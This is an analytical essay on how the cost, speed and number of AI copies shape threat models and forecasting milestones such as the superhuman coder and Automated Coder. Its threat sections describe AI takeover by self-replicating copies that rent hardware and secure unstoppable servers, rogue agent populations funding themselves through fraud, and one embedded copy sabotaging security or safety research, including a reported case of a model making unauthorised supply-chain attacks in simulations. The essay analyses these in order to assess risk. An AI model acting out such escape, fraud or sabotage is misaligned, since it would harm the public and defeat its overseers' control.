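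Neither study measures λ, because both count the output of people using AI rather than of copies working together. The bottleneck they found would ease if AI also took over the later stages. That was already happening at He and colleagues' company, where the share of changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. An organisation made up only of copies wouldn't wait for human reviewers, but it would still have to combine and test everything the copies wrote.

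### What a copy count tells a threat modeller

For work that consists of many separate jobs, a threat modeller mostly needs to know how many copies can each do the job. For one large project, that number gives the labour available at the start, but whether the project will succeed and how soon it will finish also depend on how much of the work has to happen in order, whether the copies can recognise a good result, and what they need besides labour. Adding copies doesn't help if they all lack the same crucial piece of knowledge.

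Growth in the number of copies is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Ten times as many copies means 6.3 times the effective labour at λ = 0.8 and 2.5 times at λ = 0.4, and may add nothing if coordination tools are already at their limit. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and finding the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves, which a threat modeller can't learn from counting chips.

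## Which threats depend on the amount of AI labour

One copy of a model with the skills of an ordinary engineer couldn't overpower an army, but a hundred million copies might. One copy that could guide somebody through making a dangerous pathogen might be enough to cause a disaster by itself. The main argument for counting cost and numbers in a capability level concerns threats that take a lot of work:

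1. Some catastrophes would take a large amount of skilled work, more than a few people or a few copies could do in the time available.
2. AI can supply that much work only if many copies can run and somebody can afford to run them.
3. So for those catastrophes, the danger begins when AI reaches a certain quantity of labour as well as a certain level of skill.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to the catastrophes in the first premise. Someone could accept the argument and still prefer a single-copy definition for biological weapons. The number of copies needed also depends on skill, because a much better system may need far fewer copies to do the same work. A threat modeller who specifies a number of copies therefore also has to specify how good each one is.

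### Karnofsky's takeover by numbers

The best-known version of this argument is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the Cold Takes post that is the source of the 300 million copy-years figure. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a system far more intelligent than people, which might not need many copies because it could out-plan its opponents and invent weapons they could not counter. Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if AI systems were only as capable as skilled people working remotely, because there could be so many of them. Several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

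In the scenario, the copies use their labour to earn money to rent hardware and to look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they have, so their population could reach billions. They would also need some servers that people couldn't switch off, which Karnofsky thinks they could get with the help of human allies. They could then develop enough military technology to defeat everyone else. Karnofsky made the same case in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

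Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate, and he leaves the reasons to other posts. One objection is that rival companies and governments would each have AI systems, which would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that the threat depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true only if systems with different owners end up on the same side. Otherwise, the threat depends on the size of the largest group that acts together, which could be much smaller.

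Another objection, from *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, is that countries would compete fiercely for chips and raw materials before 2036, the date he assumes. That makes it less plausible that a single company would have hundreds of millions of AI researchers. But the scenario isn't clearly safer as a result, because the same post suggests that governments might militarise AI research, which would give the AI systems an obvious way to get a protected base.

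People also disagree about whether many copies together form something more capable than each copy alone. *AGIs as collectives* compares humans with chimpanzees. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of humans built up a culture that made them far more capable together. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 post, suggests that a million systems with general human-level ability might form a collective superintelligence as soon as training ends. A commenter replied that even running a billion copies of GPT-5 wouldn't produce a single coherent superintelligence. The commenter may be right, but Karnofsky's scenario doesn't need one, since large armies and economies usually beat small ones without being coherent minds.

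Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level systems. A single copy might then break into enough servers to copy itself a few times, find human allies and start earning money to rent more servers. The scenario can start with one skilled copy, but it requires a low cost per copy, because the population can grow only if a copy earns more than it costs to run.

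### If each copy is expensive

Karnofsky wrote in 2022, when developers improved models mainly by spending more on training. OpenAI's o3 seemed to change this in late 2024, because its best results on ARC-AGI cost about $3,000 per puzzle. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), Ryan Kidd argued that if the first human-level systems were that expensive to run, Karnofsky's scenario would be "much less plausible". Kidd expected leading models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed. He became less worried about AI systems that win by numbers or speed, and slightly more worried about systems that think better than people.

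Dividing Karnofsky's 300 million copies by 1,000 leaves 300,000. By his comparison, that is roughly the workforce of a large technology company. A workforce of that size could do a lot of damage but couldn't outnumber humanity.

Toby Ord makes the argument more generally in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and in a revised version for GovAI, an AI policy research group, titled *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). In the revised version, he supposes that a developer reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much inference on each task. The chips that trained the model can then run only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that didn't need the extra inference.

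The 1% figure probably exaggerates the loss, because a model that was equally capable without the extra inference would usually be larger and so cost more to run. Ord's original essay gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. By that rule, 100 times the inference is equivalent to about 25 times the pre-training compute. Developers who scale up pre-training normally split the increase evenly between a larger model and more data, so the equivalent model would be about five times as large. On the same chips, the model that relies on inference could therefore do about 5% as many tasks as the larger one, which is still a big reduction.

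Price matters as well as the number of chips. Suppose a copy could do a $100,000 job for $2,000. Its owner could sell the work at a large profit, rent more chips and run more copies, which is the growth Karnofsky describes. If the copy needed 100 times as much inference, the job would cost $200,000 and few customers would choose the AI. Ord thinks there could be a period when human-level systems exist but cost more than human workers. During that time, researchers could study the systems and governments could see what they do before they had much effect on the economy.

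### Why the high cost may not last

Kidd points out that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, they would fall by a factor of 1,000 in three years. So his argument gives a reason to expect a delay between the first human-level system and a large population of them, but the delay could be short.

Developers may also use the extra inference to produce training data for the next model. In a comment on Kidd's post, the writer Gwern argues that this will be the main use of expensive models. A model that searches for a long time eventually finds some right answers. The developer can remove the dead ends and train a new model on what remains, so that it reaches similar answers with much less searching. On this view, a high running cost is a reason to keep the model private and continue training until the cost comes down.

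DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, shows how this can work. During training it played against itself, running its neural network thousands of times to look ahead from each position. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what this search would find, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are in the low 3,000s, so the network alone played at about a professional's level with a tiny fraction of the computation. But it was still far weaker than with search, so training captured only part of the benefit of searching.

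Go also has a clear winner, so the developer knows which games to learn from. Other commenters on Kidd's post asked where that feedback would come from for work such as summarising a book. Ord is also unsure whether the method will carry over to language models, and noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a developer use it successfully on them. The method seems most likely to work where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. If so, the expensive period might be short for AI research, much of which is coding, and longer for politics or military strategy.

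Even while copies are expensive, a developer can use them for a few valuable tasks. More pre-training usually makes every later use of a model more expensive, whereas extra inference costs money only on the tasks that get it. Ord gives the example of spending 100,000 times the usual amount on a handful of important tasks. In the appendix to his original essay, he describes a typical model that trains on 10 trillion tokens and uses about 1,000 to answer a question. Its developer could use a trillion tokens on a single question, a billion times the normal amount, without adding much to the total computing bill.

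The same applies to larger projects. Epoch AI estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's inference chips could do the work of 7 million people on tasks GPT-5 could do. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the chips could still do the work of 70,000 people. That is far more than the research staff of any AI company, but far too few to outnumber humanity. Expensive inference would therefore be a serious obstacle to the takeover Karnofsky describes, but a much smaller one to automating a company's research.

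### Raising the cost a hundredfold

One way to compare threats is to ask what would change if each copy cost 100 times as much to run. The table applies this test to the threats discussed in the following sections, which explain where the figures come from. Most of the figures are rough illustrations.

| Threat | What mainly decides it | Effect of a hundredfold cost increase |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Skill and numbers, with speed where steps must happen in order | The work of 7 million people becomes the work of 70,000 |
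| Takeover by a large AI workforce | Numbers, and therefore cost | 300 million copies become 3 million |
| Self-sustaining rogue population | Cost compared with earnings | $1,200 a year per worker becomes about $120,000 |
| Mass persuasion | Skill, because running costs are already low | A $125,000 campaign becomes $12.5 million |
| Cyberattack on one network | Skill, and speed if defenders are responding | $168 becomes $16,800 |
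| Cyberattacks on 10,000 networks | Cost and numbers, once the skill exists | $1.7 million becomes $168 million |
| Help with a biological weapon | Skill | Little, for a group that needs only a few answers |
| Sabotage by one well-placed copy | Skill and access | Almost none, because the victim pays for the copy |

### Automated AI research

If AI systems could do the work of an AI company's research staff, they might speed up the development of their own successors. This threat depends on both skill and a lot of labour, but it isn't obvious that copies have to be as good as human researchers to have this effect.

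Lukas Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, argues that AI systems could match the total output of human researchers before they match researchers individually. He estimated that AI systems running on the world's stock of chips at the time could produce at least 20 million tokens per second. If there are 20,000 AI researchers in the world, that is 1,000 tokens per second for each researcher, so the AI systems would match the researchers' total output once a token was worth a thousandth of a second of a researcher's thinking.

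If the value of a token rises gradually, AI will be doing more research than people long before each token is worth a second of a researcher's time. Finnveden therefore expects the first big contributions to come from large amounts of fairly ordinary thinking. Copies of the AI would reason for much longer than a person needs to, divide the work into small pieces, or generate many solutions and keep the best.

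This assumes, as Finnveden states in a footnote, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will do most of the research until AI systems acquire the missing skill and then overtake them by a huge margin. Evidence from teams of agents supports the assumption where a program can check the results, since ten copies of a small model sometimes beat a much stronger one. The support is weaker for choosing which experiments to run, because extra copies with poor judgement don't supply good judgement. The figure of a thousandth of a second also ignores losses from parallel work, so the break-even point is higher.

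Finnveden also raises the possibility that AI might automate research one task at a time, doing each task well. There would then be no period when many mediocre copies do the whole job. A single count of copies would be misleading, because a company could have a million copies that are excellent at programming and none that can design an experiment.

In a later discussion of Finnveden's post, a reviewer pointed out that extra inference can improve the thinking instead of just producing more of it in parallel. Finnveden answered that a long chain of ordinary thoughts still counts, even if an outsider sees only one very clever system. Their descriptions partly overlap, because a company can use the same chips for a thousand short attempts or one very long one. A single-copy definition with a high spending limit would therefore also capture some of what a fleet of copies can do.

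Finnveden also gives a reason to doubt that danger depends only on total labour. He expects research built from many modest steps to be easier to supervise than the same amount of research by a few brilliant copies, because a person could follow each step. He thinks more total inference adds a lot of usefulness for a given increase in danger. This advantage could disappear if developers trained groups of copies together and the copies began communicating in ways people couldn't read. If he is right, two fleets with the same output could pose quite different risks, and capability levels defined only by output would not distinguish them.

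### Takeover and rogue populations

Of the threats here, a takeover by copies no smarter than people depends most on numbers, because the copies have to compete with humanity as a whole. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, the training computer in Karnofsky's calculation could run 3 million for a year instead of 300 million. They might still win through better planning or by controlling important systems, but their success would then be due to skill and access rather than numbers.

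Kidd's figure of $3,000 per task now looks like a poor guide to how many copies the world could run. The top of Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2027 is 171 million agents running at once. That is roughly comparable to Karnofsky's several hundred million, although Epoch's agents couldn't do everything a remote worker can.

A rogue population is a group of AI agents that operates without human control and pays for its own computing. According to the Longterm Wiki, METR found in a 2024 analysis no decisive barrier to such a population growing to thousands or millions of human-equivalents. METR assumed that the agents could earn enough money, for example by defrauding businesses over email, and could obtain chips without legal standing.

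Running costs limit how large such a population can become. At the earlier rate of about 15 human-equivalent workers per H100, and a rental price of $2 an hour, one worker costs about $1,200 a year. A population of a million would have to earn about $1.2 billion a year. If each worker needed 100 times as much inference, it would cost about $120,000 a year. Only agents that could earn a good professional's income could then cover their costs, and the same amount of fraud would support far fewer of them. A capability level for this threat that left out cost would therefore not show whether the population could sustain itself.

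### Mass persuasion

Current models are already cheap enough to write the text for a campaign to change the minds of millions of people, so the large quantity of text it needs is not a strong reason to use a fleet definition. Suppose a government wants to hold a separate conversation with each of 50 million people, and the model writes 5,000 tokens in each. The writing would cost $125,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5, at Anthropic's price of $0.50 per million output tokens, and $10 million with Fable 5.2, at $40 per million.

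Those sums leave out the cost of reading the replies and of getting 50 million people to take part, and recruiting them would probably be the hard part. Still, the price of AI labour doesn't seem to be what prevents such a campaign. A level that required enough copies for 50 million conversations would be of little use to a threat modeller, because AI has already reached it. The uncertain part is how persuasive each conversation would be. The number of copies hardly matters for a campaign aimed at one official.

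Karnofsky ranks this threat below takeover. He considers propaganda a real concern, but says in the Cold Takes post that he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries if propaganda and similar social harms were the biggest worries about AI.

### Cyberattack

A serious attack can take very little AI labour, as results published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026 show. The institute's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show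 what the public versions would do.

A fleet definition that required 1,000 copies would be useless for this threat, since one run is enough. A cost-limited definition would work, but almost any limit would lead to the same result. Even at 100 times the price, a break-in would cost $16,800, which a criminal group expecting a large ransom could easily pay. The models' results differed because of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, and nothing suggests that more copies of it would have succeeded.

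An AI attack can be dangerous even if it costs more than a human expert's. Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI range in three of ten attempts. The blogger Bowley roughly estimates, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, while a human expert would have charged $1,750 to $2,625. A company choosing a security tester might reasonably have preferred the human, but a criminal who knew no such expert would have compared the AI's price with what the attack could earn.

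Cost and number of copies matter when an attacker has many targets. At the median price, 10,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. Most criminal groups could not afford 100 times that, or about $170 million. A threat model for a single serious break-in therefore needs different capability levels from one for simultaneous attacks across an economy, even if both describe the skill in the same words.

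### Help with a biological weapon

An attacker who lacks expert knowledge might need a model to answer only a few difficult questions. One copy can do that, so whether the threat is possible depends on the quality of its answers. The number of copies affects how many potential attackers can get help, which changes the probability of an attack.

Kidd and Ord seem to disagree about what expensive inference does to this threat. Kidd expects that terrorists who stole a frontier model would struggle to pay for much output. Ord agrees that high running costs make stolen weights less valuable for large-scale use. But he adds that misuse involving only a few tasks could become easier, because heavy spending on those tasks would let more models reach the necessary level.

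The disagreement is mostly about how much help the attacker needs. At Kidd's price of $3,000 per task, 20 answers would cost $60,000, which an organised group could probably find. A year of daily guidance, involving 1,000 tasks, would cost $3 million, which would exclude many more people. If a few answers are enough, testing the model at a low spending limit is the greater danger, because a weaker model might pass the test and still give the crucial answers to an attacker who spends more.

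### Sabotage by one well-placed copy

A single AI copy that already works inside an organisation can do damage on its own. It might weaken a piece of security software or quietly spoil research meant to make AI safer. Its success depends on whether it has the necessary access and can avoid detection. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, so one successful change can affect many organisations.

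Running costs offer almost no protection against sabotage by an organisation's own model, because the organisation pays them. A high price could even increase the danger. If a model is too expensive for routine work, its owner will use it on the most valuable projects, where a single act of sabotage could do the most harm. More copies increase the chance that one will be in a position to cause serious damage, but a developer that ran only one copy and gave it control of the company's security would still be exposed.

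## Forecasting milestones that specify cost, speed or numbers

Many forecasts of AI progress mention cost, speed or the number of copies when they define the event they predict. Katja Grace and colleagues survey thousands of AI researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could take over people's work, predicts when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has used several milestones, including the superhuman coder, the Automated Coder and Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

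| Milestone | Operative words | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task "better and more cheaply" than workers | Cost-limited |
| Davidson's full automation | AI could readily do every cognitive task, at a profit | Cost-limited |
| Country of geniuses | "Millions of instances", each 10 to 100 times human speed | Fleet |
| Superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of the company's computing | Fleet |
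| Automated Coder | A company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Cost and numbers are implied |
| TED-AI | As good as top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks" | Single-copy, in its short form |

### Cheaper than a worker

In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the spending limit is a worker's wage. A system that does an hour of bookkeeping for $10 would be within the limit where bookkeepers earn $30 an hour but not where they earn $5. The definition doesn't specify how many copies must be able to run, so a system could meet it even if the world had only enough chips for a few.

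People quoting the survey can easily omit the cost clause. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 account of its forecasting model describes the milestone as machines "outperforming humans in every possible task", with no mention of price, and gives the median date in the 2023 survey as 2047. The same survey asked when every human occupation would be fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. Both questions specify "better and more cheaply", so the cost clause can't explain the 69-year difference. Respondents apparently gave very different answers when asked about occupations instead of tasks, which is a reason not to read too much into any single date.

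Davidson counts a task as automatable once organisations could profitably adapt their work so that AI could do it, and could make the change within about a year. His model splits AI research into many tasks and forecasts the path from 20% of them being automatable to 100%. The computing power available to run the AI is a separate input. The milestone therefore limits cost but does not require a particular amount of AI labour, which is calculated in the model.

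METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) defines its milestone by the share of AI research and development that is automated, over 99%, and gives a median date of late 2032. It forecasts the amount of work separately, with most simulations giving 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

Amodei includes numbers in the definition itself. His system is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and the hardware that trained it can run millions of copies. He gives no price per copy, because the size of the training computer limits the number of copies. He also allows that slow software or the physical world may hold the copies back. This fleet definition is loose, since "millions" could mean two million or fifty million and the speed range spans a factor of ten. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting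 AGI by early 2027?* had to draft a more precise version before giving it a probability of around 6%.

### Taking the superhuman coder apart

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, gives the most detailed fleet definition. A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must also do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

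For a company with 300 engineers, this works out as follows:

300 engineers × 30 = 9,000 agents

9,000 agents × 30 = the output of 270,000 top engineers

That is 900 times what the existing staff could do, even if they were all as good as the best engineer. The figure also excludes coordination losses. If λ is 0.5, so that a hundred times as many copies do ten times as much work, the agents would do about 164 times as much as 300 top engineers (30 × √30). Lifland and Jurkovic measure time in working hours, so running the agents around the clock would multiply their output by another 4.2.

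The 5% is roughly the share of compute that the forecasters expected AI companies to use for automated research by the time they reached this milestone. It has no special connection with danger. It also isn't a price, but it can be converted to one. If the company has a million H100-equivalents, 5% is 50,000, or about 5.6 for each of the 9,000 agents. At $2 an hour per chip, an agent costs about $11 an hour to run, or about 37 cents for each hour of a top engineer's work that it does.

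Those figures depend on how many engineers and chips the company has. If it hired another 2,700 engineers, it would need 90,000 agents, and each could use only about half a chip. A company could therefore fall back below the milestone by hiring many engineers, or pass it by buying many chips, without any change to its model.

The speed requirement is more precise. It refers to time per task, not tokens per second, and specifies both the kind of work and the human used for comparison. But by Amdahl's law, a system can meet it only if delays it can't shorten take up no more than a thirtieth of the engineer's time, or 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. The programmer in the earlier example waited 50 minutes in ten hours, which exceeds that limit. In a footnote, one of the forecasters assumes that delays such as compiling code can probably be worked around.

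The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company, but didn't require it. A company could therefore have the equivalent of 270,000 engineers and still be short of good ideas or chips to test them.

### The cost-and-speed gap

One of the two forecasting methods in *Timelines Forecast* treats cost and speed as a separate step. It starts from the point when AI systems roughly match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds difficulties one at a time, such as large codebases or vague instructions, and estimates how long AI developers would need to overcome each.

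Just before the cost-and-speed step, an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on actual projects at a leading AI company that take people about a month. It works from a vague description, without ready-made tests, at the same cost and speed as a human. After the step, the system has the same skills, but there are 30 times as many agents as engineers, and each agent is 30 times as fast as an engineer. The only remaining step to the superhuman coder is an allowance for unforeseen problems.

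FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also supplied estimates. All the figures below are in months of progress at the 2024 rate, so calendar time would be shorter if AI were already speeding up research.

| Forecaster | Cost-and-speed gap, median | 80% interval | All gaps, medians added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 42.5 |
| Jurkovic | 6 | 1 to 36 | 32.6 |
| FutureSearch | 13.5 | 4.5 to 36 | 74.6 |

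Medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly, so the last column is approximate. Still, cost and speed make up 16% to 18% of the total in every row, even though FutureSearch expected the whole process to take about twice as long.

Lifland relied mainly on Epoch AI's data on how quickly the price of a given level of performance had fallen. Across benchmarks, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For trends starting in January 2024, the median was 200-fold. Results on RE-Bench implied a fall of 1,000-fold a year, but they compared two versions of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Lifland thought the jump between them was unusually large. He took a range of 10-fold to 10,000-fold a year. At those rates, a 30-fold fall takes between about four months and a year and a half. He then widened the range further.

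Jurkovic compared particular pairs of models, such as GPT-4o mini and the original GPT-4. GPT-4o mini came out roughly a year and a half later and performed about as well on benchmarks, and its output tokens cost a hundredth as much. He expected the first systems with the necessary skills to be "prohibitively expensive", with costs that would have to fall 10-fold to 100-fold before the systems were cheaper per hour than an engineer. But he also thought developers might keep running costs low all along, so the first such system could be cheap immediately.

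In FutureSearch's calculations, the time needed depends heavily on what has to improve. A 30-fold fall in cost takes 10.5 months if cost falls 50-fold a year. If meeting the speed requirement takes a further 30-fold improvement, the total is 900-fold, which takes about three years at 10-fold a year.

Lifland originally made the mistake of treating this step as making tasks 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, which doesn't provide any extra agents. Suppose an engineer does a job in an hour for $100. An agent that is 30 times cheaper and faster does it in two minutes for $3.33, which is still $100 for each hour the agent runs. The budget for 300 engineers would therefore pay for 300 of these agents, not 9,000. To run 9,000 at that speed on the same budget, each job would have to cost 11 cents, 900 times less than the engineer's price.

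In a correction added in December 2025, he says he should have reasoned about speed and copies instead of speed and cost. The correction assumes that making agents ten times as fast is worth as much as having 100 times as many, which is the same as setting λ to 0.5. The target then becomes equivalent to a 27,000-fold increase in the number of copies (30 × 30²). Lifland recalculated the gap from each set of data:

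- On the RE-Bench trend, agents become ten times as fast every four months, which is worth 100 times as many copies. Reaching 27,000 takes about 0.7 years.
- On the Epoch AI trend, the same hardware runs 15 times as many copies at twice the speed every nine months, which is worth 60 times as many copies. Reaching 27,000 takes about 1.9 years.

The corrected gap is therefore about 9 or 22 months, compared with the original 6.9. Both corrected figures fall within Lifland's original interval of 1 to 48 months.

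Under the correction, higher speed can also make up for having fewer agents. On the RE-Bench trend, the company in the example would end up with 300 agents, each 164 times as fast as an engineer. That is too few for the original definition, which requires 9,000, but enough for the AI Futures Project's later description of the superhuman coder. The later description compares the AI's total productivity with that of a company whose coders were all as good as its best coder, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

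### A human-cost limit for time horizons

Lifland and Jurkovic added a full spending limit to METR's time horizon for their forecast. They count a success only if the AI finishes at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would. METR's own researchers later pointed out, in 2026, that the time horizon lacks such a limit.

The limit didn't change the scores METR had already published, because METR had spent less on the models than people would have been paid for the same work. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI systems were about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. They were also roughly five times as fast. Because part of the cost-and-speed gap was already closed, the forecasters shortened it to 4 months in the forecast based on time horizons, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30 months.

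The limit would matter for a system that can complete longer tasks only at a higher cost. A 40-hour job costs $6,000 at $150 an hour. If a model succeeds at half of such jobs but costs $20,000 to run on each, it would have a 40-hour horizon under METR's definition but not under the forecasters' version.

A spending limit equal to human wages is much higher than the limits many evaluators use. AISI's cyber tests at 50 million tokens cost about $10 per attempt and gave a time horizon of 14 hours, while 14 hours of an expert's time costs $2,100 at $150 an hour. A limit equal to human wages would therefore allow roughly 200 times as much spending on tasks of that length, and the horizon might be considerably longer.

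Limiting an AI system to human cost also affects what counts as a human-level score. A person of average skill for the job will take longer than the average time on about half of attempts. An AI system with the same skill would succeed only about half the time, because the slow attempts would count as failures. For an AI system whose skills were as well rounded as a person's, Lifland and Jurkovic think the right reliability requirement would be a little below 50%. They chose 80% because AI systems' abilities are more uneven than people's, so a system with a good average can still have serious weaknesses.

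### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder as its main coding milestone. An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding by itself, as productively as the company's human coders could without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

The company with 300 engineers would now need AI that matches the output of those 300, instead of 270,000 of the best. The definition still limits computing, but it no longer requires a particular number of copies or speed. This is a cost-limited definition applied to a whole workforce, since any mix of skill, speed and copies meets it if the mix produces enough within the budget.

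The AI Futures Project notes that the new milestone has a "weaker efficiency requirement", but says little about why. Its newer model, which divides progress into stages, suggests a further reason. The Automated Coder marks the point where a company no longer needs people to write code, so further progress depends more on research judgement and on computing for experiments. No similar change happens when AI output reaches 900 times that of the human staff. The group also weakened the requirement for its next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which no longer has to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as the best human researchers.

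The group's shorter descriptions leave out the 5% as well. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the Automated Coder arrives when a company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. A company making that choice would have to consider how many agents it could run as well as their skill, though the wording seems to refer only to skill.

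Suppose an agent is exactly as good and as fast as an engineer, and the company has 50,000 chips available for coding. If each agent needs 5 chips, the company can run 10,000 agents and would rather lose its 300 engineers than the agents. If each needs 500 chips, it can run only 100 and would rather keep the engineers, even though the agents are just as skilled. The company could also use four times as many chips, or 20% of its computing power, to run 400 of the 500-chip agents. That might change its decision, but the short definition doesn't specify whether the company may use the extra chips.

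Readers of the AI Futures Project's post objected to the wording. One pointed out that no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI. A company that gave up either would probably fall behind its competitors and fail, so nobody could settle a dispute about the milestone by looking at what companies do. The reader also described a range of situations, from one where losing the engineers would be a catastrophe to one where the company has already dismissed them because they weren't worth paying. The milestone could fall anywhere in between. One of the forecasters accepted these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, saying the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

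Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. Labour laws make layoffs a poor measure, but a company that spends as much on AI coders as on human coders presumably values the two about equally. An outsider with access to the accounts could check the comparison.

The ratio is a useful sign of how much AI a company buys, but it doesn't show whether AI could do the work alone. Spending can be high when AI helps engineers but can't replace them. At the daily rates OpenAI reported for its researchers in August 2026, a year of 250 working days would cost about $150,000 in inference for the median researcher and $1.75 million for one at the 90th percentile, yet people still did most of the high-level planning. Spending can also fall while AI does more. If prices dropped tenfold and use rose fivefold, spending would halve.

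*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds another way to track progress towards the milestone, which is to extrapolate coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026 and that its excess over 1 would double every five months. He expects the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Raising the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

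Engineers using AI would be working 20 times as fast when AI alone only just matches people alone, probably because AI would already be far quicker at most coding tasks and have trouble only with the last few. If people did those, the combination would be much more productive than either alone.

### Milestones that name only quality

The short definition of TED-AI requires only that the system be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Read literally, it would include a single copy running on a huge computer at enormous cost.

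A footnote in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post gives a stricter version, which is a fleet definition. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, because there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

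The footnote would exclude only systems that need a lot of compute to run. Suppose there are 100 million remote jobs, the same as the earlier estimate of American knowledge workers. At the rate estimated for GPT-5, about 15 human-equivalent workers per H100-equivalent, doing a tenth of those jobs would take roughly 670,000 chips. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, so a system that needed as little compute as GPT-5 would probably pass easily. Even a highly skilled system would fail if it needed 100 times as much compute, because that would take 67 million chips.

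A reader of the AI Futures Project's April post called the definition useless unless "virtually" has a number attached. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go almost at the speed of light, where reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%. The footnote also addresses this complaint by giving a number, 95%, though it applies to jobs and the short definition refers to tasks.

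By November 2026, the forecasters were using short definitions for both of their main milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They all expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

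They describe TED-AI in the same post both as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. If the available chips could run only enough copies for a tenth of white-collar jobs, the AI would meet the first description but arguably not the second. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if each copy kept needing the same amount of computing, capacity would take almost two years to grow tenfold and cover all those jobs. Someone comparing this forecast with another therefore needs to know which description the other forecaster had in mind.

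### How far the date can move

If costs still have to fall by a factor F when the skill first appears, and they fall by a factor r each year, a cost clause adds 12 × log F ÷ log r months to the forecast. The table uses rates from the range Lifland considered in 2025.

| Fall in cost required | Costs fall 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year | 1,000-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 18 months | 10 months | 6 months |
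| 900-fold | 35 months | 21 months | 12 months |

Suppose an AI system can do an engineer's work at an engineer's cost in January 2028. A forecaster whose milestone requires only that would be right to predict January 2028. If the milestone also requires cost to fall 30-fold or 900-fold, the correct date would be between July 2028 and December 2030, depending on how fast cost falls. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore give dates almost three years apart.

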